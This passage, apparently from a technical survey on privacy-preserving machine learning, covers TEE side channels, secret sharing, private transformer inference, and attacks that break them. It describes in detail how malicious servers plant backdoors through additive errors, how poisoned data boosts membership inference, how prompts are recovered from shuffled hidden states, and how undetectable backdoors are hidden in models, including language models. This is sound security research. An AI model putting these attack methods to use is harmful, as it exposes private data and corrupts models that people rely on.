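The ε values come from a standard conversion formula, under which cutting ρ to a third cuts ε by a little under half. The paper's abstract also claims better accuracy, but the live test found neutral results for typing speed and how often users changed the keyboard's suggestions. Google seems to have gained privacy and speed at about the same quality.

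Much of this gain comes from better scheduling, which an ordinary server holding everyone's raw data could have done just as well. The TEEs are there to keep Google from reading the data it holds. One hope is that server-side training will allow much larger models than phones can handle, but the models so far have had at most 10 million parameters, a size phones could already train.

### What the host can still see

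A TEE hides the contents of its memory and messages, but the host machine can still observe side channels, which are indirect signals such as how long the messages are and how much memory the TEE uses. *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues, 2026) shows how an insider at Google could have used two side channels to get around differential privacy.

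Both attacks concern queries that add up contributions by group. Several worker TEEs each build a table of subtotals and send it to a root TEE, which combines the tables and adds noise. The workers' tables have no noise yet, so only encryption protects them in transit.

Suppose an insider wants to know whether a target uses Reddit on Android or on an iPhone. The insider sends one worker the target's encrypted upload, along with fake uploads for five apps, including Reddit, all on Android. The target's upload adds to an existing row of the table if the target uses Android, and creates a new row if the target uses an iPhone. In an early version of the software, the worker's encrypted message was 190 bytes long for Android and 217 for an iPhone. The insider could tell which phone the target used from the message's length, regardless of how much noise the root added later.

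Memory use revealed the same information. The table reserves more memory whenever the number of groups reaches certain fixed thresholds. An insider could fill it with invented groups until it was one group short of the next threshold, then add the target's upload. If the upload contained a new group, the table would grow, and standard monitoring tools on the host would show a burst of activity.

Bell-Clark and colleagues repaired the first leak by adding a random amount of padding to each message:

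padding = max(0, τ + η)

Here η is random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one contributor can change the message's length. This noise can be negative, but a message can't be shorter than its contents, so the constant τ shifts the padding upwards. In the rare cases where τ + η is still negative, the padding is zero, and δ covers the small additional risk. Their implementation uses

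τ = Δ + (Δ/ε) ln(1/(2δ))

If Δ were 27 bytes, with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁴, τ would be about 257 bytes. Apart from δ, any given length would be at most e ≈ 2.7 times as likely for an iPhone user as for an Android user, or the reverse. The insider also sees the published result, so the padding's ε adds to the query's ε.

Padding of 257 bytes more than doubles a 200-byte message, but it doesn't grow with the number of groups. In Bell-Clark and colleagues' tests, the relative overhead halved each time the number of groups doubled. For the memory leak, they propose making the table grow at a random point before it is full, but they have not implemented this.

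Information can still leak through other channels, including the timing of messages and the order in which a TEE reads its data and code. Observing the memory accesses requires full control of the host, which the operator has. SNPeek, a research tool for attacking AMD's TEEs, can interrupt a program whenever it accesses a page of memory. It can also detect when a stored value changes, because AMD's memory encryption always turns the same value at the same location into the same ciphertext. Oblivious RAM, a technique that disguises which locations a program reads and writes, could hide the access pattern, but it slows the program and uses more memory. Secret per-user functions probably make side channels easier to exploit, as Eichner and colleagues concede. For example, an operator could write a function that takes longer whenever a text contains a certain word.

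### Physical attacks

Eichner and colleagues excluded attacks by people with physical access to the server, arguing that they require great sophistication and have no known remedy. In 2025, academic researchers published several such attacks on current Intel and AMD TEEs. They placed inexpensive devices between the processor and its memory to observe or redirect the encrypted traffic, and sometimes recovered attestation keys. With such a key, an attacker could pass off an ordinary computer as a genuine TEE, and a key service that accepted its attestation would release the decryption keys to it.

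These attacks are a particular problem for a design meant to protect users from the server's operator, since the operator may own the building that houses the hardware and so have physical access to it. The remaining protection is organisational. Eichner and colleagues argue that privacy fails only if the hardware's security fails and an insider also exploits the failure. This is a reasonable defence against a few corrupt employees, but a much weaker one against a company that decides to cheat.

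### Encryption inside the hardware

One answer is to keep individual contributions unreadable even inside the TEE. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a Google system that runs secure aggregation inside TEEs. As in Willow, each phone sends one encrypted message and a committee decrypts only the total. Here the committees are small groups of phones, and the total includes noise for differential privacy. Attestation proves that the server is running the published protocol.

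An attacker who broke into the TEE would find only encrypted contributions and the noisy total, and one who corrupted a committee would still have to get past the hardware. A single contribution should therefore stay hidden unless both layers fail. One attacker might defeat both, however, because an operator with physical access to the servers might also be able to enrol enough fake phones to control a committee.

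The system's first use is to measure how well Android's on-device safety features detect unwanted content. Its cryptographic layer can only compute sums, so Gboard's model training and Recorder's transcript sorting, which need readable text inside the TEE, still depend on the hardware alone.

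## Training and running models on hidden data

Multiparty computation lets several servers jointly train or run a whole model on data split into pieces that look random to each server. Homomorphic encryption lets a single server do this on data it cannot decrypt. Neither method relies on isolated hardware, but both are far slower than ordinary computing, and neither stops the finished model or its answers from revealing information about the data.

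### Multiplying shared numbers

Suppose a hospital wants two servers to multiply 6 by 7 without either server learning the numbers. All arithmetic is again modulo 100. In additive secret sharing, the hospital splits each number into two shares that add up to it, choosing the first at random. It splits 6 into 81 and 25, and 7 into 40 and 67. Either share alone is a random number.

Addition needs no communication. The first server adds its shares to get 21, the second gets 92, and together these make 13. Multiplication is harder, and the usual method relies on a Beaver triple, named after the cryptographer who proposed it in 1991. This consists of two random numbers, a and b, and their product c, which someone has split between the servers in advance:

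| | x = 6 | y = 7 | a = 5 | b = 3 | c = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server 1 | 81 | 40 | 50 | 90 | 31 |
| Server 2 | 25 | 67 | 55 | 13 | 84 |

Each server subtracts its share of a from its share of x and announces the result. The two results, 31 and 70, add up to d = x − a = 1. In the same way, the servers obtain e = y − b = 4. Neither number reveals anything about x or y, because neither server knows a or b. Since x = a + d and y = b + e,

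xy = c + d·b + e·a + d·e

Each server computes the first three terms from its own shares, and server 1 also adds d·e. Server 1 gets 31 + 90 + 200 + 4 = 325 ≡ 25, and server 2 gets 84 + 13 + 220 = 317 ≡ 17. These are shares of 42. The servers need a fresh triple for every multiplication, and the method protects the data only if they don't pool their shares.

With homomorphic encryption, the client encrypts its input, the server adds and multiplies the ciphertexts, and only the client can decrypt the result. This takes only one message in each direction, but each ciphertext contains a little random noise that grows with every multiplication and eventually makes decryption impossible. Before that happens, the server must reduce the noise with a slow procedure called bootstrapping. In a comparison in *EncFormer* (2026), bootstrapping took 338 of the 623 seconds that THOR, a purely homomorphic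 system, needed for one layer of a small language model. Hybrid systems such as EncFormer avoid bootstrapping by using encryption for the large matrix multiplications and switching to secret shares for the steps in between.

### The cost of activation functions

Activation functions and other nonlinear operations take little compute on ordinary hardware, but they account for most of the delay in multiparty computation.

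Some neurons output z if z is positive and zero otherwise, so computing their output requires the sign of z. If two servers hold shares that add up to z modulo 100, and the numbers from 50 to 99 stand for negative values, then the shares 81 and 25 represent 6, while 81 and 5 represent −14. Neither server can determine the sign from its own share, so they have to compute it jointly from the binary digits of both shares, including the carries, without revealing any of those digits.

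Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, constantly use exponentials and divisions, which need long chains of multiplications. Some systems approximate eˣ as (1 + x/256)²⁵⁶, which takes eight successive squarings and gives 2.713 for e instead of 2.718.

Many systems therefore change the model to suit the cryptography. *EncFormer* replaces softmax, a function that uses exponentials to turn scores into proportions, with (x + c)⁵/R, where c and R are fixed numbers. Computing this takes three multiplications between shared values. The model needs retraining for each task to adapt to the substitutes. Its accuracy fell from 92.4% to 91.8% at judging sentiment and from 72.6% to 70.0% at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Slightly less than half of the loss on sentiment came from the substitutes and retraining, and the rest came from running the model under encryption.

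### What private inference costs now

Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, reviewed 62 systems for running transformers privately. Of these, 55 assume semi-honest parties and only 4 allow for malicious ones. The largest model that any of them ran under conventional cryptographic protection had 13 billion parameters. The system was SIGMA, in 2024, and nobody has since exceeded that size without weakening the protection or changing the type of model. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Puma*, ran the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA-7B on three servers. All the systems in this table assume semi-honest parties:

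| System and model | Parties | Network | Time | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EncFormer, BERT-base (110 million parameters) | client and server | 1 Gbps, 0.3 ms round trip | 2.1 min per input | 2.2 GB |
| EncFormer, BERT-base | client and server | 100 Mbps, 80 ms round trip | 8.9 min per input | 2.2 GB |
| EncFormer, BERT-large (340 million) | client and server | 100 Mbps, 80 ms round trip | 20.6 min per input | 5.8 GB |
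| Puma, LLaMA-7B | three servers | 20 Gbps | 2.7 min per token | 2.1 GB |
| SIGMA, 13 billion | two servers and a dealer | local network | 38 s per token, after preparation | 19 GB, plus 419 GB of keys |

At Puma's speed, an answer of 200 tokens (words or parts of words) would take about nine hours. Without encryption, BERT-base takes 4.5 milliseconds on a single graphics processor, so EncFormer is almost 30,000 times slower even on a fast network. EncFormer's times combine measured computation with network delays calculated from the number of messages and bytes.

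SIGMA's time of 38 seconds is the shortest, but it excludes the work of a trusted dealer, which prepares keys that the servers can use only once. Sending 419 GB of keys at 9.4 gigabits per second would take another six minutes. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) made this kind of inference 1.24 to 1.5 times faster and the keys 20–24% smaller. By default, it treats the model's parameters as public and hides only the client's input.

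Differences like these make it hard to tell how quickly the field is advancing. Das and colleagues checked all 1,891 pairs of systems and found one pair whose published results were directly comparable, because one system's developers had reimplemented the other. They extrapolate that a 70-billion-parameter model would take between two minutes and several hours per token, depending on the method, and even two minutes is much too slow for a chatbot.

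According to *CryptoGen* (2026), most earlier systems classified a text or produced a single next token rather than generating whole answers. To generate text efficiently, a transformer stores intermediate results for every earlier token, and CryptoGen keeps this store encrypted between steps. *Cachemir* (2026) does the same with homomorphic encryption alone. Both systems assume semi-honest parties.

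### Copying a model through its answers

Private inference is often meant to protect the provider's model as well as the client's data. But the client has to receive the model's answers, and enough of them can reveal the model.

Suppose a provider's model has one neuron and computes f(x) = 3·max(0, 2x − 4) + 1. A client who knows only that there is one such neuron queries the model at x = 0, 1, 3 and 4, and receives 1, 1, 7 and 13. The first two answers lie on a flat line and the last two on a line with slope 6. The lines meet at x = 2, so the model must be 1 + 6·max(0, x − 2), which is the same function. In 2020, Carlini and colleagues used such bends to recover the weights of larger networks, treating the problem much like recovering a secret key in cryptography. The method needs precise numerical answers, so a provider can make it harder by rounding them or returning only a label.

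Even a perfect ideal functionality would give the client the same answers, so it would allow the same attack. *SecDTD* (2026), which follows the usual convention of leaving the result unprotected, suggests that differential privacy could limit what the result reveals. Differential privacy can protect individual training records, but someone could still make a useful copy of the model without learning anything about any one person in the training data.

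Some systems avoid computing activation functions cryptographically by revealing the network's internal values to the client in a shuffled order, which can make inference tens of times faster. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (2026) shows how a client can undo the shuffling. The client obtains several sets of internal values that are almost equal but shuffled differently, and aligns them by matching each number with its nearest counterpart. The client can then solve for the weights.

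This is difficult with text because changing even one word may change the internal values a lot. The attack instead relies on small random rounding errors that the protocol introduces. It worked on two small language models, Pythia-70m and GPT-2. These systems are faster because they release information that a full multiparty protocol would have hidden.

### Errors that nobody can see

*Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (2025), a survey, acknowledges that existing systems are weaker against malicious parties. It gives the example of a party that refuses to send data, which stops the computation but leaves the data private. A party that sends incorrect messages can do more damage.

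In the multiplication above, server 2 could change its final share from 17 to 27. The product would become 52, and server 1 couldn't tell, because 27 looks as random as 17. Server 2 still wouldn't know the product, but it would know that the result is 10 too high. Nearly every semi-honest protocol allows such additive errors.

Lehmkuhl and colleagues showed in *Muse* (2021) that a malicious client can steal a model's weights during private inference. Whatever the data, the client can switch a neuron on by adding a very large number to its input, or off by subtracting such a number. The client can then examine parts of the network separately, which is much easier than finding bends in the whole network's output.

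In *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC*, Jagielski, Rachuri and colleagues (2025) applied additive errors to training. In their main setting, data owners split their records among several servers, one of which is malicious. This server must choose its errors without seeing the records or the model's current weights.

The attack is simplest for logistic regression, which predicts a probability p from a weighted sum of the inputs. If the true label is y, the gradient for weight i is (p − y)·xᵢ. The servers compute this as a product, so an error of vᵢ in the multiplication shifts that gradient by exactly vᵢ. To find a harmful shift, the malicious server trains its own model on similar data, works out which gradient would plant a backdoor in that model, and adds it to the gradient in the real training.

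Jagielski and colleagues tested this backdoor attack on clothing images (Fashion-MNIST), shopping records (Purchase) and hospital records (Texas). The backdoor worked on more than 99.9% of inputs containing the trigger, and accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by at most 2.3%. In a second attack, the server made the model misclassify five chosen test examples every time.

A gradient from one neural network is useless in another, because two networks can behave identically with quite different weights. For two-layer networks, the server instead changed a single neuron's incoming weights so that the trigger activated it, and its outgoing weight so that it pushed the prediction towards the chosen class. This also planted backdoors very reliably and reduced accuracy by no more than 4%.

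The server can attack privacy too. It can add an error to the predicted probability so that the model trains on a record as though the label were wrong. The record then leaves a stronger trace in the model, which makes membership inference easier. For logistic regression on the hospital records, an attacker who wrongly identified one in 1,000 non-members as members could recognise 76% of the members, up from 3% without the errors. For logistic regression on the shopping records, the share rose only from 1.9% to 4.5%.

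In the most extreme version, the server made one image's gradient about 10,000 times larger in the last batch of training, so that the image overwrote the weights. The recovered clothing images differed from the originals by an average of 1.7% of the pixel range for logistic regression and 3.6% for neural networks. Overwriting the weights reduced the model's accuracy to 10%, the level of random guessing.

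All these experiments used small models and simulated a protocol's errors in ordinary arithmetic instead of running a real one. The simulations did include the approximate activation functions that real protocols use, and small models are typical of the field because private training takes so many computing resources.

### Does reputation deter cheating?

People who defend semi-honest protocols often argue that an established company would not risk being caught. This argument assumes a rational participant instead of a malicious adversary. The company stays honest as long as pL is greater than G, where p is the chance of being caught, L is the resulting loss and G is the gain from cheating. Jagielski and colleagues reply that p can be almost zero.

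The evidence for backdoors is convincing. Nobody has an honestly trained copy of the model to compare against, so a drop in accuracy of one or two percentage points would look like ordinary variation. Even if the participants suspected cheating, a semi-honest protocol would not reveal which server was responsible.

The reply is weaker for attacks on privacy. The membership attack lowered the accuracy of neural networks on the shopping records by about 8% on average, which someone might notice, and the reconstruction attack leaves the model obviously broken. A server also can't target a particular person's record unless it knows the order in which training uses the records. Concern for its reputation may therefore deter a company from stealing a particular image this way, but offers little protection against a backdoor.

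### Choosing poisonous data

A participant can also attack other people's privacy while following every step of the protocol, by choosing what data to contribute. In *Truth Serum*, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) studied an attacker who adds records to the training set once and can then only query the finished model.

An attacker who wants to learn whether a particular record is in the training set needs the victim's copy to make a difference to the model. Adding more copies of the record doesn't help, because the model would then memorise it whether or not the victim had contributed it.

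Suppose a nearest-neighbour classifier labels an image by a majority vote of the three most similar training images, and the attacker wants to know whether a certain picture of a ship is among the victim's data. The attacker adds two copies of the picture to the training set, one labelled "ship" and one labelled "dog", and a very slightly altered copy also labelled "dog". A single query with the original picture then reveals whether the victim has it. If the victim does, the three nearest images are exact copies, and the vote is two to one for "ship". If not, the altered copy is the third-nearest image, and the vote is two to one for "dog".

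For neural networks, Tramèr and colleagues added several copies of the target to the training set, all with the same wrong label. They trained 128 models on random halves of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, to learn how a model behaves with and without each target. For one picture of a ship, the models originally gave the correct label at least 99.98% confidence, whether or not the picture was in their training set. After 16 mislabelled copies were added, that confidence was between 0.4% and 28.5% if the original was in the training set, and at most 2.4% if it wasn't.

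With eight poisoned copies per target, about 0.03% of the training set, the attack correctly identified 59% of members and misclassified one non-member in 1,000. Without poisoning, it identified 7% of members. To save computing time, the experiment targeted 250 images at once, so it used much more poison in total, and the models' accuracy fell from 92% to 88%. A repeat with 50 targets gave similar results.

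Poisoning had the largest effect on ordinary images, which are usually safe because a model treats them much the same whether or not it was trained on them. Among the 5% of images that were hardest to identify as training data, adding four mislabelled copies raised the detection rate from 0.1% to 43%. People whose data is typical are therefore protected only if no attacker targets them.

Attackers could also use the same idea to reveal other kinds of information. On census records, 16 mislabelled copies raised the share of women the attack correctly identified from 1% to 30%, again with one false alarm per 1,000. In another test, the attacker looked for a six-digit secret in a small language model's training text. The median number of guesses needed to find it fell from 9,018 to 230 when the attacker could choose the text before the secret and insert 64 copies of that text followed by zeros.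 Those insertions made up about 0.3% of the data, and few attackers could choose the words before someone else's secret.

In the experiment closest to multiparty training, two parties each supplied half the data. The malicious party gave all its images the same label to try to expose every image the other party had contributed. With one false alarm allowed per 1,000 images outside the training set, the share of the victim's images detected rose only from 9% to 16%. But when the attacker aimed to find half of the victim's images, the share of images outside the training set wrongly identified as members of it fell from 24% to 3%.

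Tramèr and colleagues conclude that neural networks make poor ideal functionalities. People can work out in advance what the result of a sum or a comparison might reveal, but this is hard for a neural network even when the inputs are honest. A malicious participant can also change the network's answer by changing the data it contributes.

### Actively secure protocols

A protocol that is secure against malicious parties prevents all the additive attacks. One common method attaches a check value to every shared number. Suppose the servers hold shares of a secret key k = 17 that neither knows. They also hold shares of the product, 42, and of its check value, 42 × 17 = 714 ≡ 14. If server 2 adds 10 to the product, it must also add 10k to the check value, which it can't calculate without k. Otherwise, a later check fails because 52 × 17 = 884 ≡ 84, not 14. Real protocols use a modulus so large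 that an attacker has almost no chance of guessing k.

The additional calculations and messages create substantial overhead. *SMASH* reports that earlier maliciously secure systems had a "performance collapse" when applied to large models, mainly because they converted between types of shares and because communication grew quadratically for nonlinear operations. *SMASH* aims to remove these bottlenecks. *Mosformer* (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025) offers a maliciously secure design for three servers.

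Jagielski and colleagues suggest protecting only the most vulnerable steps. In one training system, softmax takes less than 1% of the computing time, so an actively secure version would add little to the total. This version would stop the attacks that tamper with predicted probabilities, including the boosted membership inference, but not those that shift the gradient directly.

One option is to check a random fraction α of the multiplications. An attacker who makes m errors then goes undetected with probability (1 − α)^m. One Fashion-MNIST attack altered about 1.5 million products, so checking one in 50,000 would almost certainly catch it. An attack with only 15,000 errors would go undetected about 74% of the time. Nobody yet knows how to make these checks unpredictable while keeping their overhead low.

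Active security does not stop a client from copying a model through its answers, or a participant from supplying poisoned data, because both can do this while following the protocol.

### Ensembles and differential privacy

SafeNet, which Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea proposed in 2022, defends against poisoned data by having each party train a model on its own data. The protocol then combines the models' votes. With five parties, one poisoned model cannot change the result if the other four agree. Other parties' models are never trained on the attacker's mislabelled copies, so the copies cannot turn those parties' records into outliers. However, each model learns from less data, and an ensemble of two has no honest majority if one party is an attacker. The votes can still reveal something about the data behind each model, and a client can still try to copy the ensemble.

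Training with differential privacy limits what the model and its answers reveal about a record even when other records are poisoned, because the guarantee holds whatever the other records contain. Tramèr and colleagues did not test differential privacy, but they tried a simpler measure, capping each example's influence without adding noise. A moderate cap greatly weakened the attack on individual images but had no effect on the two-party attack. A much stricter cap reduced ordinary membership inference almost to chance, but poisoning could still make it up to three times as successful, and the model's accuracy fell from 91% to 87%.

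If the servers apply differential privacy inside a semi-honest protocol, a malicious server could use additive errors to tamper with the cap or the noise. Guaranteeing privacy against such a server would require an actively secure protocol, at least for those steps.

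## Hard problems: defences that lacked one and attackers who have one

Multiparty computation and homomorphic encryption are so slow that researchers have looked for faster ways to hide data from whoever trains or runs a model. Several of their proposals resemble cryptography, with secret keys and a huge number of ways to scramble the data, but they lack a reduction. Cryptographers use reductions to show that anyone who could break a new scheme could also solve a problem long believed to be hard.

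### What a reduction proves

A reduction shows how to turn any successful attack on a scheme into a solution to the hard problem. Michael Rabin's 1979 encryption scheme is a simple example. The owner of the key multiplies two large secret primes and publishes the product, N. Anyone can encrypt a message by squaring it modulo N, and an attacker has to find a square root modulo N to read it.

A program that finds square roots modulo N could also be used to factor N. For N = 77, you could pick a random number, say 10, and give the program its square, 100 ≡ 23 (mod 77). Four numbers have this square: 10, 32, 45 and 67. The program's input is the same whichever of them you picked, so half the time it returns 32 or 45. If it returns 45, the difference 45 − 10 = 35 shares the factor 7 with 77. This method also works for primes hundreds of digits long. Nobody knows a practical way to factor products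 of such primes on an ordinary computer, so nobody should expect to find a program that computes these roots either.

The reduction assumes rather than proves that factoring is hard, so it replaces trust in a new scheme with trust in the difficulty of an old problem that many people have tried to solve. Some widely used ciphers have no reduction and rely instead on decades of failed attacks. A large number of keys is no substitute for a reduction or a record of failed attacks. A cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another has 26! ≈ 4 × 10²⁶ keys, yet newspaper readers solve such ciphers as puzzles by looking for common letters and short words.

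### InstaHide

In instance encoding, the owner of a dataset scrambles the examples, publishes the result and lets anyone train a model on it with ordinary software. InstaHide, which Huang, Song, Li and Arora proposed in 2020, encodes each private image by blending it with several others, pixel by pixel, and then randomly flipping the signs of the pixel values. It won a Bell Labs Prize.

Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, defined the setting formally. An encoding E turns a dataset S into a published dataset S̃, and a learner L trains on S̃ alone. Under their stronger definition of privacy, an adversary who sees S̃ should not be able to guess which of two candidate datasets it came from noticeably better than chance.

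They proved that, except in trivial learning problems, no encoding can meet this definition if the resulting model has at least 51% accuracy on ordinary examples. For any such encoding and learner, an adversary can choose a labelling rule and two correctly labelled datasets of n examples that differ in only one example, whose label is the same in both. The adversary then has a probability of 1/2 plus an amount of order 1/n of correctly guessing which dataset the owner encoded.

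For 5,000 examples, an advantage of 1/n is only 0.02 percentage points. Cryptographers would still call this a failure, because they want an advantage so small that no realistic number of attempts would reveal it. Differential privacy allows small advantages by design, so the theorem doesn't rule it out.

A second theorem is more damaging to schemes that, like InstaHide, encode examples and labels separately. It assumes that the trained model also has some accuracy on encoded examples, and that the learning problem includes many independent yes-or-no labels. Suppose models could predict 20 such labels from an encoded image. Two random images agree on all 20 only about one time in a million, so the labels would nearly identify the original. The theorem shows that the more accurate the models are on encoded examples, the more reliably an adversary can tell two encodings apart.

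Neither theorem shows how to recover an image. Carlini and colleagues showed how by attacking 5,000 encodings of 100 private images, which InstaHide's designers had released as a public challenge. They first took the absolute value of every pixel, which made the sign flips irrelevant. They then trained a neural network to recognise when two encodings included the same private image, and used it to sort the encodings into groups. Within each group, they treated the other blended images as noise and removed it by solving a system of linear equations. They recovered nearly identical copies of all 100 images. Blending in more images made the attack stronger.

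The challenge made attacks easier by giving the attacker 50 encodings of each image. But a second attack needed only one encoding, provided the attacker had the public images that InstaHide blends in. This attack failed on a small fraction of images, and the researchers couldn't try it on the challenge because the designers had not released those public images.

InstaHide's security depended on the assumption that nobody can efficiently tell whether two encodings share a source image. No reduction connected this task to an established hard problem, and an ordinary neural network was later found to do it.

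### Shuffled hidden states

For each token of a prompt, a language model computes a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates from layer to layer. Some private inference systems save time by revealing these numbers in shuffled order. This can let a client steal the model's weights, as the last section described, and can also let whoever runs the model read the client's prompt.

*PermLLM* (2024) describes one such system, which combines secret sharing with shuffling and runs a 6-billion-parameter model at about 3 seconds per token. Puma, which reveals no hidden states, needed minutes per token for a model of similar size. Like PermLLM, STIP and Centaur reveal shuffled hidden states. The papers on all three systems justified this by the number of possible orders. A hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 4,096 numbers, which can be arranged in more than 10^13,000 ways. *CENTAUR*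 (2024) added that nobody had yet broken such a scheme for transformers.

*An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) recovers prompts from shuffled hidden states without searching through the possible orders. In most current language models, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. An attacker with the model's weights can therefore recover the prompt one token at a time, trying every possible token at each position until one produces a matching hidden state. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a 50-token prompt takes at most 6.4 million trials instead of 128,000⁵⁰. Trying likely tokens first cut this to about 100 trials per token, or roughly two minutes per prompt.

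Shuffling the numbers within a hidden state hardly helps, because the attacker can sort the numbers in both the hidden state and the candidate's before comparing them. If a candidate token gives (0.3, −1.2, 0.8), every shuffled version sorts to (−1.2, 0.3, 0.8). If the system also shuffles the order of the tokens, the attacker compares each candidate with all the hidden states that remain unmatched. Against both kinds of shuffling together, the attack recovered 97.6% to 99.9% of 1,000 prompts exactly, depending on the model and layer.

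STIP and Centaur also relied on a theorem about distance correlation, a measure of how strongly two quantities depend on each other. According to the theorem, a random linear transformation followed by shuffling leaves, on average, less distance correlation with the original vector than randomly projecting the vector to a single number does. The designers assumed that nobody could recover a vector from one number. But an attacker only has to identify which of 128,000 tokens produced the number, and that may be possible if each token gives a different one. Thomas and colleagues also proved that one pair of variables can have lower distance correlation than another and yet be easier to reconstruct from each other. The original theorem also treats each token separately, whereas the attack uses each hidden state's dependence on earlier tokens.

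The attack doesn't cover a system that shuffles all the numbers of all the tokens together. Adding a little random noise before shuffling may also help. When Thomas and colleagues tried this, a score for the overlap between the recovered and original text fell from 1.00 to 0.07, with no measurable loss in the model's performance. They warned that a better attack might still succeed. *Hidden No More* (2025), the later conference version, reports that the attack works against various defences based on shuffling and noise, and proposes dividing the tokens among several parties instead.

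Shuffling data into one of many possible orders may not protect it from an attacker who can submit prompts. *When Shuffling Fails* (Yi, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied KV-Cloak, which protects the intermediate values that a language model stores for earlier tokens. KV-Cloak applies secret linear transformations, adds a secret marker to one row of each block and shuffles the rows. A block of 16 rows has about 2 × 10¹³ possible orders. But if the attacker submits the same token 16 times, the rows are identical apart from the marker, so shuffling can produce only 16 different results. Subtracting one result from another cancels the token's contribution and exposes the secrets.

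KV-Cloak reuses the same secrets for other people's prompts. An attacker who could read the protected storage recovered every token in the test prompts, but not their order. A language model then largely reconstructed the order. Yi and colleagues recommend ordinary authenticated encryption, which suits this case because the data only has to stay unreadable while in storage. PermLLM can't use it in the same way because its servers have to compute with the values.

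The shuffling schemes assumed that no attack would be much faster than trying every order. A shuffled list still contains all the original numbers, which an attacker can try to match. Secret sharing avoids this because a random share looks the same whatever the data.

### Proof-of-learning

Proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021, aims to show that someone trained a model and did not steal it. The trainer regularly saves the model's parameters and records which data and settings led from each saved version to the next. A verifier reruns the training between some of the saved versions and checks that the results are close to those the trainer saved. The results rarely match exactly, because graphics processors introduce small random differences, so the verifier must allow a tolerance δ.

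The designers compared this to proof-of-work, in which a valid answer shows that somebody used computing time. They hoped that a thief with only the finished model and the training data would need as much computation to fake a training history as to train the model. They tested several ways of faking one, but had no reduction to show that doing so was at least as hard as solving a problem already believed to be hard.

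*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a fake that takes less computation and exploits the tolerance. Suppose a model has one parameter, the stolen value is 1 and the tolerance δ is 0.1. The thief claims to have started at 0 and saved the values 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 1. For each stretch between saved values, the thief supplies data altered so that the gradient is almost zero. When the verifier reruns the stretch from 0.05, the parameter barely moves and ends about 0.05 from the claimed value of 0.10. The verifier accepts it because the gap is smaller than δ.

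Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), who included several of the scheme's designers, agreed in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that the scheme was insecure, but disputed this demonstration. Zhang and colleagues had let the thief save the model only every 100 steps, with a tolerance of 10%. The verifier should choose those settings, and the attack stopped working when Fang and colleagues made both the interval and the tolerance ten times smaller. Zhang and colleagues had also proposed altering data to produce one large jump to the stolen model, but neither team could make this work. A small image has 3,072 pixel values, which give little control over an update to 270,000 parameters.

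Fang and colleagues report that their attacks work under different settings and take much less computation. One exploits verifiers that check only the largest updates because fake training records are expected to contain unusually large jumps. A thief can do some genuine training with large updates, which the verifier checks, and invent the rest.

Fang and colleagues list three assumptions that the scheme needs. Honest training must be reproducible within a known tolerance, a few valid steps must guarantee that the others are valid, and constructing a valid history from the finished weights must take at least as much computation as honest training. The third is the closest to a cryptographic assumption, and proving it would require answering open questions about how neural networks learn. They had no practical attack on it. They also found that a tolerance proportional to the size of each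 update stopped every attack known at the time, but could not prove that it would stop future ones.

Choi and colleagues proposed further repairs in 2023, including tests of whether the model has memorised its claimed training data. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that they tested these only against single attacks, not combinations, and still counts robust proof-of-learning as unsolved.

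### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Attackers can use hard problems too. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it alter any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it. The bank would like to test the model for this backdoor before using it.

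Goldwasser and colleagues proved two results about hiding backdoors in models. The first applies to any classifier and assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. A malicious trainer can produce a backdoored version of the classifier such that, without the trainer's secret key, no efficient tester can find any input on which the two versions differ, even if it can query both. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the size of the problem. Even someone who has seen many backdoored inputs can't make a new one without the key. Fine-tuning the model by gradient descent may not remove the backdoor.

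This result does not cover a tester who can inspect the model's parameters. The second result does, but only for two simple training methods, one using random Fourier features and the other using networks with a single hidden layer. The trainer uses the prescribed algorithm and data, and tampers only with the random numbers. No efficient tester can distinguish the backdoored model from an honest one, even one who sees all the parameters, the training data and the random numbers. The proof for Fourier features assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve, and the proof for the networks assumes that a hidden pattern planted in random data is hard to find.

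The theorems limit what anyone can certify about an untrusted model. Even if an ideal training method produced classifiers with no adversarial examples, a malicious trainer could build a classifier in which every input has an adversarial example, and no efficient test based on queries alone could tell the two apart. The theorems give no reason to think that ordinary models contain such backdoors, and they don't show that a trainer could hide one in a modern language model from someone who can read its weights.

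Attackers who only contribute data have less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers a backdoor whose trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training can learn the rule from those examples, a defender with as many correctly labelled examples can learn it too by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the backdoor doesn't work.

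In Kaneko's experiments with four language models of 7–9 billion parameters, the attacker and the defender both succeeded when the rule depended on one secret position in the input, but neither did better than chance when the rule was as hard to learn as a lattice problem. In practice, the defender needs examples that trigger the backdoor, and an attacker can make these hard to find. The theorem also does not cover attackers who optimise the poisoned inputs themselves, alter the weights or control the random numbers, as in Goldwasser and colleagues' second result.

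### Filters weaker than the model

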